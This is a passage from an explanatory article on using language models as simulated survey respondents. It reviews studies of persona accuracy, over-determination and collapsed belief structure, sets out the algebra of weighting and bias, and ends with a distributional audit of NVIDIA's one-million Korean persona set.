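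Ratto compared the models with a baseline that assigns every group the survey's average answer, and the models did worse. A model can do worse than this baseline even when it correctly predicts the direction of the difference between two groups. Suppose 45% of men and 55% of women support a policy. The baseline estimates 50% for both, so it is off by 5 points for each. A model that estimates 35% for men and 65% for women gets the direction right but is off by 10 points for each.

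Depending on the topic, the models in Ratto's study either exaggerated or compressed the differences between groups, and they rarely reproduced which groups differed most. On some questions they erased differences in lived experience, such as access to services, while exaggerating differences by education, sex and race. They were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. Some of these groups also write a disproportionately small share of web text, but comparing answers cannot establish that missing text caused the lower accuracy.

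In Ratto's results, the distortion changes with both the topic and the model, so a researcher cannot correct it by shrinking every group difference by the same factor, as they could with a consistent exaggeration. Two models sometimes misrepresented the same group in different ways on the same question, so a correction worked out for one could make the other's answers less accurate.

Errors are larger still for people who combine traits that seldom go together. Shor and colleagues compared answers from 18 models, from very small ones to large commercial ones, with those Americans gave to the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a large academic survey. The models did better than random guessing, and larger ones generally did better than smaller ones, but their accuracy fell substantially for groups such as Black Republicans. The method worked worst for the people whom pollsters struggle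 to interview, though some advocates have promoted simulated respondents as a way to reach them.

Shor and colleagues trace much of the problem to how heavily the models rely on party. If the persona is a Republican, the model tends to give the standard Republican answer, and the persona's other traits have little influence. This is often a good guess for a white Republican but may not be for a Black Republican, because people who belong to a party that most of their racial group rejects can differ from the party's other members in many ways.

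Multilevel regression also uses shared traits to fill in rare demographic cells, but it estimates from real answers how much party, race and region matter for each question. A language model's weighting of these traits comes from its training, and the researcher cannot see or re-estimate it.

The weighting is also unstable. Shor and colleagues gave the models the same information about each person in the same words and changed only the order of the items. This could change the topline by ten points or more, enough to reverse the result of most polls. Without human answers, a researcher cannot tell which order gives the better estimate.

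### Whether personas help

*Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026) tested whether giving a model a persona improves its answers, using 31 questions from the American part of the World Values Survey. The model received each question twice, once with a persona and once without. Each persona had up to eight traits taken from a real respondent, including age, education, occupation, income, religion and ethnic group.

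Across more than 70,000 respondent-question pairs, the personas did not clearly improve the overall match with human answers, and in many cases they made it significantly worse. Results for most questions changed very little. The declines were concentrated in a small set of questions and in underrepresented groups, so the personas mainly moved the error from some people to others.

The two models in this test, Llama-2-13B and Qwen3-4B, are small, and the first dates from 2023. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports better results with the much newer GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. The study used the LISS panel, which has surveyed the same Dutch households for many years. Each persona contained up to 34 of a panel member's background traits and, in the fuller versions, that person's earlier answers. The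 models predicted answers that the same people gave in 2023 or later.

For each question, Jia and colleagues measured the gap between the distributions of simulated and human answers, with 0 meaning a perfect match. For GPT-5.4 on the panel's core questions, the gap was 0.53 with no personal information, 0.38 with the background traits, and 0.31 when the model also received a summary of the person's earlier answers, along with the specific answers most relevant to the question. The other two models showed the same pattern. The personas worked best on stable matters such as family, religion and political values, and worst on personality and social life.

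This result seems to contradict Ratto's finding that models do worse than a flat average because the two studies used different baselines. Jia and colleagues started from a much lower one, the model's own answer with no information about the respondent. A tuned model asked the same question 500 times tends to repeat itself, so almost any persona brings the distribution closer to the human one just by adding variety. Ratto compared the models with the true survey average, which a researcher can know only after interviewing people.

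The two studies also examined fairness across different traits, which may explain why their findings seem to disagree. Jia and colleagues found that accuracy was about the same across gender, age group and household stage. Ratto found that the models were less accurate for disadvantaged groups, with gaps by education, income, employment and race. Jia and colleagues did not compare accuracy across any of those four traits. An audit that checks only age and sex could therefore miss the groups that a model represents worst.

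Adding detail to a persona can make simulated answers less accurate. Taday Morocho and colleagues cite earlier work in which a language model invented the personas and answered for them. The more detail the model invented, the further the simulated population drifted from real election and survey results. The extra detail in the Dutch study probably helped because it came from real people.

Adding a single trait to a persona can help a model reproduce differences between countries. Suchecki and Florès review a 2026 study by Wang that compared average answers across countries in the European Social Survey. When the persona did not include a country, the typical correlation between simulated and human country averages was −0.03, so the model's answers contained no useful information about where people lived. Naming the country raised the correlation to 0.52, which still accounts for only about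 a quarter of the variation between countries, and the results differed greatly from question to question.

### Too little disagreement within groups

Even if a model gets every group's average right, it can still misrepresent how much people in the group differ. The variance of the answers to a question, a standard measure of spread, has two parts:

total variance = variance between profiles + average variance within profiles

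A profile is a complete set of persona traits. Variance between profiles comes from differences in their average answers, while variance within a profile comes from disagreement among people who share all of those traits.

Suchecki and Florès measured both parts with a matched design. They drew 14,000 people from the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries, and built a persona from each person's traits and personal values. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, two inexpensive models from 2025, answered 15 questions as these personas, on topics such as trust, immigration, climate and religion. Because every simulated respondent has a human counterpart with the same profile, the mix of people cannot explain any difference in the answers.

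The profile explained 19% of the variance in real people's answers, compared with 70% in Gemini's simulated answers and 73% in GPT-5-mini's. Suchecki and Florès call this over-determination, because the persona determines the model's answer far more than it determines the answer of the person it describes. They also express the explained part as a fraction of the human variance. Dividing one set of figures by the other gives a rough estimate of the remaining variance.

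| Variance, as a fraction of the human total | Between profiles | Within profiles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real respondents | 0.19 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.62 | about 0.27 | about 0.89 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.47 | about 0.17 | about 0.64 |

Gemini's answers have more than three times the human variance between profiles and about a third of the human variance within them. Its total variance is still close to the human total, so a researcher who checked only the total would find little wrong. The standard deviation between profiles is about 1.8 times the human figure for Gemini and about 1.6 times for GPT-5-mini.

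This helps to explain Pew's finding that simulated respondents exaggerate group differences, but it does not fully explain Ratto's. If a model gets the direction and pattern of the differences right but multiplies them by 1.8, its error for each group is 0.8 times the group's true difference from the average. That is still slightly better than giving every group the average. To do worse, a model has to exaggerate by more than a factor of two or get the general level or the pattern wrong. The two studies used different models and surveys, but Ratto found errors in the pattern, and Suchecki and Florès found that each of their models shifted all of its answers by a characteristic amount.

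Simulated answers stay close to the average for a profile, so a researcher who wants to know the typical view of a certain kind of person might learn more from one simulated answer than from one interview. Suchecki and Florès estimated the typical human answer for every profile and correlated it with the answers that models and real people gave. The correlation was 0.59 for Gemini and 0.55 for GPT-5-mini, compared with 0.44 for real people, whose answers vary much more around the typical one. The advantage disappears after a few interviews, because the individual differences among real people average out and the model's error does not.

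Asking the same persona many times does not restore the missing variety. Suchecki and Florès repeated their questions and found that the variation between runs was only 12% of the variation among people with the same profile. Survey weights cannot restore it either, because if the simulated members of a cell all give nearly the same answer, the cell will look nearly unanimous under any weights.

The models also give traits the wrong weight. Suchecki and Florès estimated that personal values, such as the importance a person places on tradition or security, accounted for about a third of the predictable part of real people's answers, but more than half for Gemini and about 70% for GPT-5-mini. Country influenced the models less than it influenced people. The trait closest in meaning to the question usually had the most influence, so a persona described as valuing tradition might give a traditional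 answer about religion almost regardless of where the person lives.

Removing the three most influential traits from the persona cut the variance explained by about half, but half of Gemini's 0.62 is still more than the 0.19 that the full profile explained among people. When only the most influential trait was removed, the next one took its place on 13 of the 15 questions.

### Beliefs that fit together too neatly

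Over-determination also affects which combinations of answers a simulated person gives. Many people hold views that together do not match any party's programme, such as support for both higher taxes and stricter immigration rules. A model that infers every answer from a few traits will produce fewer of these people.

In *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, Barrie and Cerina (2026) compared 28 models' answers to 52 attitude questions with human answers from the 2024 General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. They measured constraint, political scientists' term for how much knowing one of a person's opinions helps predict the others. One measure was the share of variation in the answers that a single underlying dimension, such as left to right, could explain. The simulated respondents were substantially more constrained than the human ones.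 They overemphasised the main dimension and lacked some of the weaker patterns that cut across it.

Barrie and Cerina then removed the influence of the persona's demographic traits from both sets of answers. This reduced constraint far more for the models than for people, so much of the models' excess consistency came from the traits in the persona. This agrees with the European results, even though the survey, the country and most of the models were different.

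Suchecki and Florès put a number on the loss with the participation ratio, which estimates how many independent dimensions a set of answers has:

participation ratio = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

Each λ is the variance along one independent direction in the data. The ratio would be 15 for 15 unrelated questions with equal variance, and 1 if a single dimension determined every answer. It was 9.7 for the human answers, 5.0 for Gemini's and 5.3 for GPT-5-mini's, so the simulated answers varied along about half as many independent directions as the human ones.

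This matters a great deal to anyone who studies types of voters or customers, but little for a single topline figure. Jia and colleagues sorted the real Dutch respondents into clusters by their answers, sorted the simulated ones separately, and checked whether the same people ended up together. With one partial exception, the agreement was close to chance. Suchecki and Florès also cite Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), who searched for the closest simulated match to each real person in two American surveys. All six of their models left some people without a close match. In their main tests, the models did worse than drawing each answer at random from the human percentages, regardless of the person's other answers.

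### Predicting individual people

Companies that sell digital twins often promise not only a realistic population but also twins that can stand in for a particular customer or voter. Some accuracy figures seem to support this. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) cites results from Twin-2K-500, a public dataset for building twins of more than 2,000 people from their answers to over 500 questions. On held-out questions, the twins gave the same answer as the real person 72% of the time. People who were asked the same questions again later repeated their own answers only about 82% of the time, so the twins' accuracy was 88% of the human figure.

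Accuracy of this kind is easy to misread, because a model can get many answers right without any information about the individual. If 80% of people own a smartphone, answering "yes" for everyone is 80% accurate. In the Dutch study, nearly all of GPT-5.4's accuracy came from predicting common answers. It matched 47.8% of people's answers to the core questions with no information about them. The 34 background traits raised this to 50.7%, and the person's earlier answers raised it to 53.1%.

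Correlation is a better test because a model can't score well by giving everyone the same answer. Suchecki and Florès describe 19 preregistered studies with detailed digital twins, in which the correlation between twins and their human originals averaged about 0.2. The twins therefore captured about 4% of the variation among people (0.2 squared). More information about each person made the twins differ from one another more realistically, but did not lead them to the person's actual answers.

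In the European study, the correlation between simulated answers and those of the matched individuals was 0.28 for Gemini and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini. The profile explains only 19% of the variance in people's answers, so even a perfect guess at the typical answer for each profile would correlate at about 0.44 with individuals' answers. A poor match with individuals is therefore no objection to using simulated respondents for population estimates, as long as the averages are right, though it is a serious objection to using a twin to decide what one person thinks.

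### Errors in the human surveys

All of these comparisons treat the human survey as correct, but every survey has errors. Random error is the easiest to allow for. According to Pew's methodology for its August 2026 survey, the margin of sampling error for 5,166 respondents was plus or minus 1.6 percentage points. For a group one tenth that size, it would be about 5 points. Sampling error in a survey like this is too small to explain a 15-point error for Black respondents, but it could partly explain a 30-point error for a group with only a dozen human respondents.

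Suchecki and Florès considered whether random error could also explain over-determination. People sometimes misread a question or change their minds, which adds variance that no profile could explain. If such noise made up half the variance in the human answers, the profile would explain 38% of the rest, still only about half the figure for the models. The gap persisted at every level of reliability they tested.

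Systematic errors are harder to deal with and depend heavily on how the survey found its respondents. Pew Research Center (2023) gave the same questionnaire to 29,937 adults in six online samples. The three samples of volunteers were about half as accurate as the three that pollsters had recruited at random. When a model's answers differ from those of a volunteer survey, the model's answers may be closer to the truth.

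Cleaning human survey data can make it less accurate. Pew Research Center (2026) tested three ways of using official voter records to remove bogus respondents from volunteer samples. All three modestly increased the samples' overestimate of Democratic support in the 2024 election. Bogus respondents tend to say they voted for the winner, in this case Trump, so their false answers had partly offset that overestimate. A simulated sample that matched the uncleaned data would have come somewhat closer to the election result than one that matched the cleaned data, but only because it reproduced the false answers.

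A model and a survey may share the same error. Both leave out people who avoid the internet or dislike answering questions from strangers. If these people hold different views from everyone else in their cell, the survey and the simulation could agree closely and both be wrong. This can also happen when people give answers that make them look good. If respondents overstate how often they vote and the model learned from text containing the same exaggeration, the model will appear accurate when compared with the survey. Only an outside record, such as an election result, can reveal the error.

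### Surveys in the training data

Language models train on web text that includes published poll results, so a model may have already seen the answers to the questions researchers use to test it. Shor and colleagues point out that the early successes with the American National Election Studies could reflect memorised results, inference about how people think, or both. Memorised results would be of little use to a pollster, who needs estimates for questions nobody has asked yet.

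In Morris and colleagues' experiments, errors were about 2 points on questions that pollsters ask every week and up to 12.8 points on less familiar ones. Memorisation would produce this pattern, but the pattern does not prove it. Opinions about Trump are closely tied to party, so a model could estimate them well from party alone. New and obscure questions have weaker ties to party, so a model that relied on party would do worse on them even if it had memorised nothing.

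Researchers can reduce the risk by testing a model on surveys conducted after its training ended. In the Dutch study, Jia and colleagues built each persona only from answers given before 2023 and tested it on later ones. This kept a person's own test answers out of the persona, but the test answers were from 2023 and 2024, and all three models are newer than that, so published results from those surveys could still have reached the training data. Memorised percentages would help a model match the overall distribution of answers much more than they would help it predict which person gave which answer. The Dutch results fit this pattern, with large gains on distributions and small ones on individuals, although over-determination would also produce it.

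## What weighting can and cannot remove in theory

In the comparisons with human surveys, many of the simulated group averages were wrong. Simple algebra shows how weighting affects such errors, whatever the model or survey. The error of a simulated estimate is exactly the sum of composition error and within-cell error.

### Dividing the error

Each cell j has a share of the simulated sample (sⱼ) and a share of the target population (pⱼ). Its simulated members give an average answer mⱼ, and its real members would give an average answer tⱼ. The raw estimate is Σ sⱼmⱼ and the truth is Σ pⱼtⱼ. Adding and subtracting Σ pⱼmⱼ splits the gap between them:

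raw estimate − truth = Σⱼ (sⱼ − pⱼ) mⱼ + Σⱼ pⱼ (mⱼ − tⱼ)

The sum that compares shares is the composition error, and the sum that compares answers is the within-cell error. Hou and Wang (2026) derive the same split in *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data*. Poststratification replaces every sⱼ with pⱼ, so the composition error becomes zero. The within-cell error does not contain sⱼ, so it does not change.

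Suppose a researcher simulates a poll on a policy that 40% of non-graduates and 60% of graduates support. The simulated sample has too many graduates, and the model overstates support in both groups.

| | Non-graduates | Graduates | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the population | 65% | 35% | 100% |
| Share of the simulated sample | 40% | 60% | 100% |
| True support | 40% | 60% | 47% |
| Simulated support | 50% | 62% | 57.2% raw, 54.2% weighted |

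The composition error is (0.40 − 0.65) × 50 + (0.60 − 0.35) × 62 = 3.0 points. The within-cell error is 0.65 × 10 + 0.35 × 2 = 7.2 points, of which 6.5 come from non-graduates. The weighted estimate still shows a majority for a policy that most people do not support.

In the human poll, the same weights lowered the estimate by five points. Here they lower it by only three, because the model's estimates for the two groups differ by 12 points, while the groups really differ by 20. If the model's estimates had differed by 40 points, weighting would have moved the overall estimate by ten. Wrong cell averages therefore also make the correction for composition too small or too large.

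Hou and Wang point out that the size of each part depends on the order of the subtraction. Multiplying the differences in shares by the true averages, instead of the simulated ones, gives a composition error of 5.0 points and a within-cell error of 5.2, but the total is still 10.2. The version with simulated averages is more useful here because it predicts how far weighting will move the estimate.

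Raking can leave some composition error because it matches the totals for each trait but not necessarily the share of every cell. The remaining error depends on how far the model's cell averages depart from a sum of separate effects for age, sex and other traits. Suchecki and Florès found that their two models combined traits in a largely additive way, as people do, which suggests that the remaining error is often small.

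Song and Hong (2026) stress in *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* that even a perfect demographic match limits the error of an estimate only if the answers within each cell are right.

### When weighting makes an estimate worse

Composition error and within-cell error can have opposite signs. In an example from Hou and Wang, two groups each make up half of the population, and support is 30% in one and 70% in the other, so true overall support is 50%. The simulated sample draws 70% of its members from the less favourable group, which lowers the estimate, but the model overstates support by ten points in both groups, which raises it.

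The raw estimate is 0.70 × 40% + 0.30 × 80% = 52%, two points above the true value of 50%. Weighting the groups equally raises the estimate to 60%, because it removes a composition error of −8 points that had partly offset a within-cell error of +10.

In general, weighting makes an estimate less accurate when the composition error and the within-cell error have opposite signs and the composition error is less than twice as large as the within-cell error. A researcher who looked only at the topline might blame the weights, even though the remaining error came from the model's answers within cells.

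Within-cell errors can also cancel one another. If the model in this example gave 50% for both groups, the national estimate would be exactly right, but the 40-point difference between the groups would disappear. The error could go unnoticed until someone applied the same cell averages to a region where the less favourable group makes up 80% of the population. The estimate there would still be 50%, while the true figure would be 38%. This is a serious problem for combining simulated answers with MRP, because the main reason to use MRP is to produce local estimates.

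The fairly accurate toplines and large subgroup errors in the first test by Verasight are a real case of such cancellation.

### Why the within-cell assumption fails for a model

A cell average in a human poll is at least an average of real opinions, whereas a simulated answer is a prediction about the group. Suchecki and Florès describe it roughly as

simulated answer ≈ g × f(persona) + δ + a small random part

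Here f(persona) is the typical human answer for that persona, g stretches or shrinks the differences between personas, and δ shifts every answer to the question by the same amount. The formula is a simplification, because the models' pattern of differences only partly matches the human pattern.

Weights have no effect on δ because they add up to one. If every simulated answer is ten points too high, every weighted average is also ten points too high. In the European data, the average size of the shift was 0.44 standard deviations of the human answers for Gemini and 0.50 for GPT-5-mini. On a yes-or-no question that splits the public evenly, 0.44 standard deviations would be 22 percentage points.

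The clearest case was interest in politics, where 33.2% of the real Europeans said they were "quite interested", compared with 79.7% of Gemini's simulated respondents and 88.6% of GPT-5-mini's. A weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest cell averages, so if every simulated cell is above 60%, no set of weights can bring the average down to 33%.

Rectification subtracts the shift, which helps but requires real human answers. When Suchecki and Florès removed the average shift from each question, the mean squared distance between the model's answers and the typical human ones fell from 0.83 to 0.59 of the human variance for Gemini, and from 0.77 to 0.43 for GPT-5-mini. Questions about obedience and loyalty to leaders remained a problem for both models because they exaggerated the effect of personal values on the answers.

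The assumption also fails for people missing from the training text. Suppose a poll reaches only 10 older rural women who do not use the internet, when it should have reached 50. A pollster can count each of them five times, and the result, though imprecise, rests on 10 real opinions. In a simulated sample, counting each of 10 such personas five times gives more weight to the model's prediction of these women's opinions without making it more accurate.

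The model's answers may also give no sign that it lacks relevant information. When Suchecki and Florès withheld the three most influential traits from each persona, GPT-5-mini's answers generally became more concentrated. The share choosing the most common option rose from 45% to 55%.

Hou and Wang give a more general reason why no reweighting can solve this. Two populations can have the same demographic make-up but different opinions. For example, 40% of non-graduates might support the policy in one country and 50% in the other. A researcher with only the census and the model's answers would have identical data for both, so any calculation must return the same estimate, which is wrong for at least one of them. Only answers from real people, or some outside assumption about what people think, can distinguish between the two.

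### More answers, less noise, the same bias

A researcher can buy a million simulated answers for far less than a thousand interviews, but the additional answers reduce only one part of the error. If M is the number of independent simulated answers and σ² is their variance, then

mean squared error = σ² / M + bias²

Suppose 45% of people would say yes and 50% of the model's answers are yes. The typical error, the square root of this formula, is about 7.1 points with 100 answers and 5.2 points with 1,000, and it never falls below 5 points however many answers are collected.

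The stated uncertainty keeps shrinking as more answers are simulated. Hou and Wang calculated how often a standard 95% interval would contain the true 45% in this case. This coverage is 81.4% with 100 simulated answers but only 10.9% with 1,000, because the larger sample produces a narrower interval around the wrong number. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM-Based Survey Simulations*, Huang, Wu and Wang (2025) therefore limit the number of simulated answers so that the interval stays wide enough to allow for the model's errors.

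Human polls have a milder version of the same problem. *survey statistics total margin of error ii* (2026), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, cites an analysis of election polls from 1998 to 2014 in which the actual error was about twice what the reported margins implied. Few researchers have checked whether error margins for simulated respondents are accurate. Of the 27 empirical reports that Hou and Wang reviewed, 23 compared the overall distribution of simulated answers with that of human answers, but only two tested interval coverage.

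Combining simulated answers with real ones can make an estimate less accurate if the researcher mistakes low noise for accuracy. In another of Hou and Wang's examples, a human survey has a standard error of 5 points and no bias, while a simulated estimate has a standard error of 1 point and a bias of 10. Weighting each estimate by its precision, as is usual, gives the simulation 96% of the weight. The combined estimate then has a typical error of almost 10 points, about twice that of the human survey alone. The best weight for the simulation is about 20%, which only reduces the typical error from 5 points to about 4.5, and finding that weight requires an estimate of the bias.

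### Meng's identity and how far it carries over

In *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes* (2018), the statistician Xiao-Li Meng showed why a very large sample of people can also mislead. For n people out of a population of N,

sample average − population average = ρ × √((N − n) / n) × σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the answers in the population, and ρ is the data defect correlation, which is the correlation across the population between being in the sample and giving a certain answer. The formula is an identity, so it holds exactly for any sample, random or not.

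This formula explains the extreme case from Kawano and colleagues, in which 3 million records are worth about 400 random ones. With n at 3 million and N at 300 million, √((N − n)/n) is about 9.95. If opinion is evenly split, σ is 50 points, so a correlation of 0.005 produces an error of 0.005 × 9.95 × 50, or about 2.5 points, which is also the standard error of a random sample of 400.

A correlation of 0.005 is nearly 90 times what random sampling would typically produce, which is roughly 1/√N, or about 0.00006 here. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) notes that a researcher cannot measure ρ from the sample alone, because everyone in the data is in the sample. Measuring it requires an outside benchmark.

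Post-training and what outsiders write about a group also shape a model's answers, so the answers aren't simply an average of the opinions of the people who wrote its training text. If they were, the identity would apply to that text. "Being in the sample" would mean having written something that reached the model, and a slight link between writing and opinion could cancel the benefit of having so much text.

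The identity does not fit simulated answers themselves, because it assumes that each answer in the sample is the true answer of someone in the population. The sample size also loses its meaning, since a researcher could generate ten million answers for a country of 400,000 people. N − n would then be negative, and the formula would require the square root of a negative number.

Even for human surveys, the identity accounts for sampling bias but not for other survey errors. *Big data, big problems* (2021) makes this objection to an analysis that used Meng's framework to explain why two very large surveys overestimated COVID-19 vaccination in the United States. If some people wrongly report that they were vaccinated, a correlation calculated from the survey's total error will include their mistakes and make the selection look worse than it was. Wrong answers are the main concern with a model,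 so a data defect correlation for simulated respondents would be hard to interpret.

Kawano and colleagues use a weighted version of the identity to show that a pollster can reduce bias either by weighting to remove the selection effect or by predicting people's answers from their traits so well that the remaining errors are unrelated to who took part. MRP and simulated respondents both rely on prediction, and both need real answers to check the remaining errors.

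### Would finer cells or richer personas help?

When the within-cell assumption fails, pollsters sometimes add a trait, as they did with past vote after 2016. Researchers could try the same with simulated respondents, adding party, values and personal history to age, sex and education until each cell contains only people who think alike.

Dividing respondents by a trait before weighting works in a human poll because their real answers have already been collected. Doing the same with simulated respondents achieves nothing if the personas do not mention the trait, because the model's answers cannot depend on it. Adding the trait to the personas produces new answers, which may be better or worse.

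Suppose 60% of non-graduates belong to a party where 20% of non-graduate members support the policy, and the rest belong to one where 70% do. True support among non-graduates is then 40%, but the model estimates 50% when the persona omits party. When the persona includes party, the model might estimate 10% and 85% for the two groups. Both estimates are wrong, but their weighted average is 40%, which is correct. The model might instead estimate 35% and 90%, which average 57% and increase the error from 10 points to 17.

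In some experiments, richer personas improved the simulation. Suchecki and Florès describe a test by Sen, Ahnert and colleagues (2026) on vote choice in 2024. Adding attitudes such as party identification and ideology helped more than any other choice. Hou and Wang report on a study by Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2026) of 1,052 American adults. Models given only demographic traits matched 60.4% of a person's answers to General Social Survey questions. Models given long interviews and earlier survey answers matched 72.8%, not far below the 79.5% of answers that people matched themselves when asked the same questions twice.

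Other tests found no gain from describing people in more detail. Suchecki and Florès cite an analysis of the Twin-2K-500 data in which accuracy was 76.5% with demographic traits alone and 75.7% with 500 of each person's own answers. Morris and colleagues added voter records, attitudes, step-by-step reasoning and a better model, and their estimate of Trump's approval got worse. Hou and Wang report that in Pew's test, the average error across nearly 300 questions was about 12 percentage points even with detailed profiles. In Taday Morocho and colleagues' experiment, personas with several traits mostly moved the error from some groups to others.

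Morris and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. The language model may give a new trait far too much influence because nobody has fitted the model to real answers that show how the trait relates to the question. The source of the information also matters. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) concludes that personas help mainly when they contain evidence of real behaviour from people who represent the target population, not simply when they are longer.

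Richer personas can reduce within-cell error, but won't necessarily, and they make poststratification harder because it requires the population share of every cell. A census shows how many women over 60 have no degree, but not how many of them distrust their neighbours and value tradition. A researcher would have to estimate those shares from another human survey, which would have its own coverage gap.

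In the extreme case of this reply, the persona already includes the person's answer to the question. The assumption is then certain to hold, but the researcher has already surveyed the people the model was meant to replace. Hou and Wang warn that when an interview contains a near-copy of the test question, the model retrieves the answer instead of predicting it.

### A framework for errors in simulated surveys

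Survey researchers use a standard framework called total survey error to classify the errors that can occur in a poll. It separates errors of representation (coverage, sampling and nonresponse) from errors of measurement (questions that miss the intended concept, wrong answers and mistakes in processing). It also distinguishes bias from random variation.

Sen and colleagues adapted this framework to language models in *Total simulated survey error* (2026). According to Suchecki and Florès, the adapted version covers a simulated survey from design to analysis and assigns each error to the stage that caused it. The simplified comparison below shows how some familiar errors carry over and which of them weighting can reduce.

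| Type of error | In a human poll | In a simulated survey | Effect of weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The address list omits some people | The personas omit a group, or the training text contains little of its writing | Can correct a group's share, if it has at least some personas, but not the model's ignorance of it |
| Sampling | Chance decides who is selected | Chance decides which personas and answers appear | Little; more answers reduce it |
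| Nonresponse | Some people decline | The model refuses or gives an unusable answer | Helps if the remaining answers in the cell are typical |
| Measurement | People misremember or misreport | The model shifts answers or reacts to the order of the traits | None |
| Processing | A coder misreads an answer | Software assigns free text to the wrong option | None |
| Adjustment | The population totals are out of date | Weights made for human respondents do not suit the model | Weighting is the cause |

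A researcher who builds one persona from each survey participant can easily attach that participant's weight to the simulated answer. Sen and colleagues' framework treats this as a possible adjustment error, because reusing the weights assumes that people and models share the same errors of representation. For example, a pollster might double the weight of one party's voters because they seldom respond. If the personas leave out past vote, doubling the weight of those voters' simulated answers does not bring in that party's views.

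Suchecki and Florès left their main results unweighted partly for this reason, then applied the European Social Survey's weights as a check. With the weights, the share of variance explained by the persona fell by 0.3 points or less for the models and by 1.3 points for people, so over-determination was as strong as before.

A task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research, the main professional body for US pollsters, also starts from total survey error. Its report, *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026), concludes that the established principles remain valid but need adapting to systems that can answer the same question differently each time and change without notice. An update can change a model's within-cell errors overnight, while a human population's opinions usually shift slowly. The task force therefore advises researchers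 not to assume that a model will perform well because it did so in the past or on another task. It also wants them to disclose how many human respondents a study had and how they validated the AI's work.

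## Experiments that reweight simulated samples

If the algebra is right, correcting the mix of personas should remove composition error and leave within-cell error unchanged. Researchers can test this without new interviews by weighting the personas to match official population counts and checking the resulting estimates against an existing survey.

### Drawing personas from population totals

Argyle and colleagues built each persona from a real survey participant, so their method required an existing survey. In *Random Silicon Sampling*, Sun, Lee and colleagues (2024) tried to do without individual participants. They took the overall distributions of eight traits in the 2020 American National Election Studies, including race, age, party and ideology, and drew each trait of each persona separately. They then asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 how these 5,441 personas would vote.

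Over ten runs, personas with separately drawn traits gave Joe Biden an average share of 57.4%, compared with 58.9% among the real participants. Personas copied one by one from the participants were less accurate, at 55.6%. This is odd, because drawing traits separately loses the links between them and produces too many liberal Republicans and conservative Democrats. The copied personas had the right mix, so their error of 3.3 points was essentially all within-cell error. The separate draws seem to have added a composition error of about 1.8 points in the opposite direction. If so, their overall estimate was closer because two errors partly cancelled, and correcting the mix would have made it less accurate.

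The vote was also an easy question. GPT-3.5 appeared after the 2020 election, so the result could have been in its training data. Sun and colleagues measured the mismatch with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. The divergence averaged 0.0004 for the vote, but on ten other political questions the averages for demographic groups ranged from 0.25 for white respondents to 0.63 for Black respondents, with independents at 0.58.

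### An audit of one million personas

In April 2026 NVIDIA released Nemotron-Personas-Korea, a free set of one million fictional South Korean adults that researchers can download instead of inventing their own personas. A statistical model assigned each persona's age, province, occupation and other traits using official statistics, and a language model wrote a description of each persona's life. Song and Hong divided the personas into 204 cells, one for each combination of two sexes, six age groups and 17 provinces, and compared each cell's share of the personas with its share of the real population.

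They summarised the differences with total variation distance, the measure that Jang and colleagues applied to survey answers. For a mix of people it is

distance = ½ × Σⱼ |sⱼ − pⱼ|

Here sⱼ is cell j's share of the personas and pⱼ is its share of the target population. Suppose three cells make up 50%, 30% and 20% of a population but 46%, 31% and 23% of the personas. The differences are −4, +1 and +3 points. Their absolute values add up to 8 points, and the distance is half of that, or 4 points.

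No subgroup's share can be off by more than 4 points. Both sets of shares add up to 100%, so the total surplus equals the total shortfall, and each is 4 points. A subgroup that contains every cell with a surplus and no cell with a shortfall is off by exactly 4 points, and so is the subgroup made up of all the other cells. Any other subgroup is off by less, because it includes only part of the surplus or shortfall, or includes some of both, which offset each other.

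The same reasoning limits composition error, which is Σ (sⱼ − pⱼ) mⱼ. On a yes-or-no question, each cell's average answer mⱼ lies between 0 and 1. The sum is largest when everyone in the surplus cells says yes and everyone else says no, which makes it equal to the distance. Composition error therefore can't exceed the distance, whatever the model answers, but total error can because it also includes within-cell error, which the distance doesn't limit.

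The personas' distance from South Korea's resident register for April 2026 was 1.81 percentage points, about the margin of error of a random sample of 2,900 people. Most of the mismatch involved age. People aged 70 and over made up 16.3% of registered adults but 15.2% of the personas, while people aged 19 to 29 were overrepresented.

For comparison, Song and Hong report that a million people drawn at random from the register would typically differ from it by 0.51 points. A set with the correct totals for sex, age and province, but no association between them, would differ by 5.20 points. The personas' gap is much closer to the first figure, though chance alone does not explain it.

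Raking reduced the distance from 1.81 to 0.73 points. The remaining distance came from associations between the traits, which raking does not correct. Poststratification on the 204 cells reduced the distance to zero by construction. This was possible because every cell contained at least 246 personas.

The weights stayed close to one, ranging from 0.91 to 1.09 with raking and from 0.87 to 1.24 with poststratification. Their design effect was about 1.002, so they reduced precision almost not at all. By contrast, design and weighting cut the effective sample of Pew's 2026 reference survey by nearly half. The personas needed so little correction because NVIDIA had based them on official statistics and there was no nonresponse.

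Finer cells would be harder to correct. Splitting age into single years gives 2,754 cells, 25 of them empty, and raking reduces the distance from the register from 4.21 points to 2.19. Much of the remaining distance is due to chance, since a random sample of one million, raked the same way, would usually be between 1.67 and 1.79 points away. But a good match for people in their twenties may not hold for 23-year-olds in one province.

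### The choice of reference population

The distance also depends on the date and definition of the official count. This table shows how far the same million personas were from four such counts.

| Official count | Distance before raking (points) | Distance after raking (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Resident register, April 2026 | 1.81 | 0.73 |
| Resident register, January 2025 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Resident register, October 2024 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
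| Census of Korean nationals, November 2024 | 0.56 | 0.54 |

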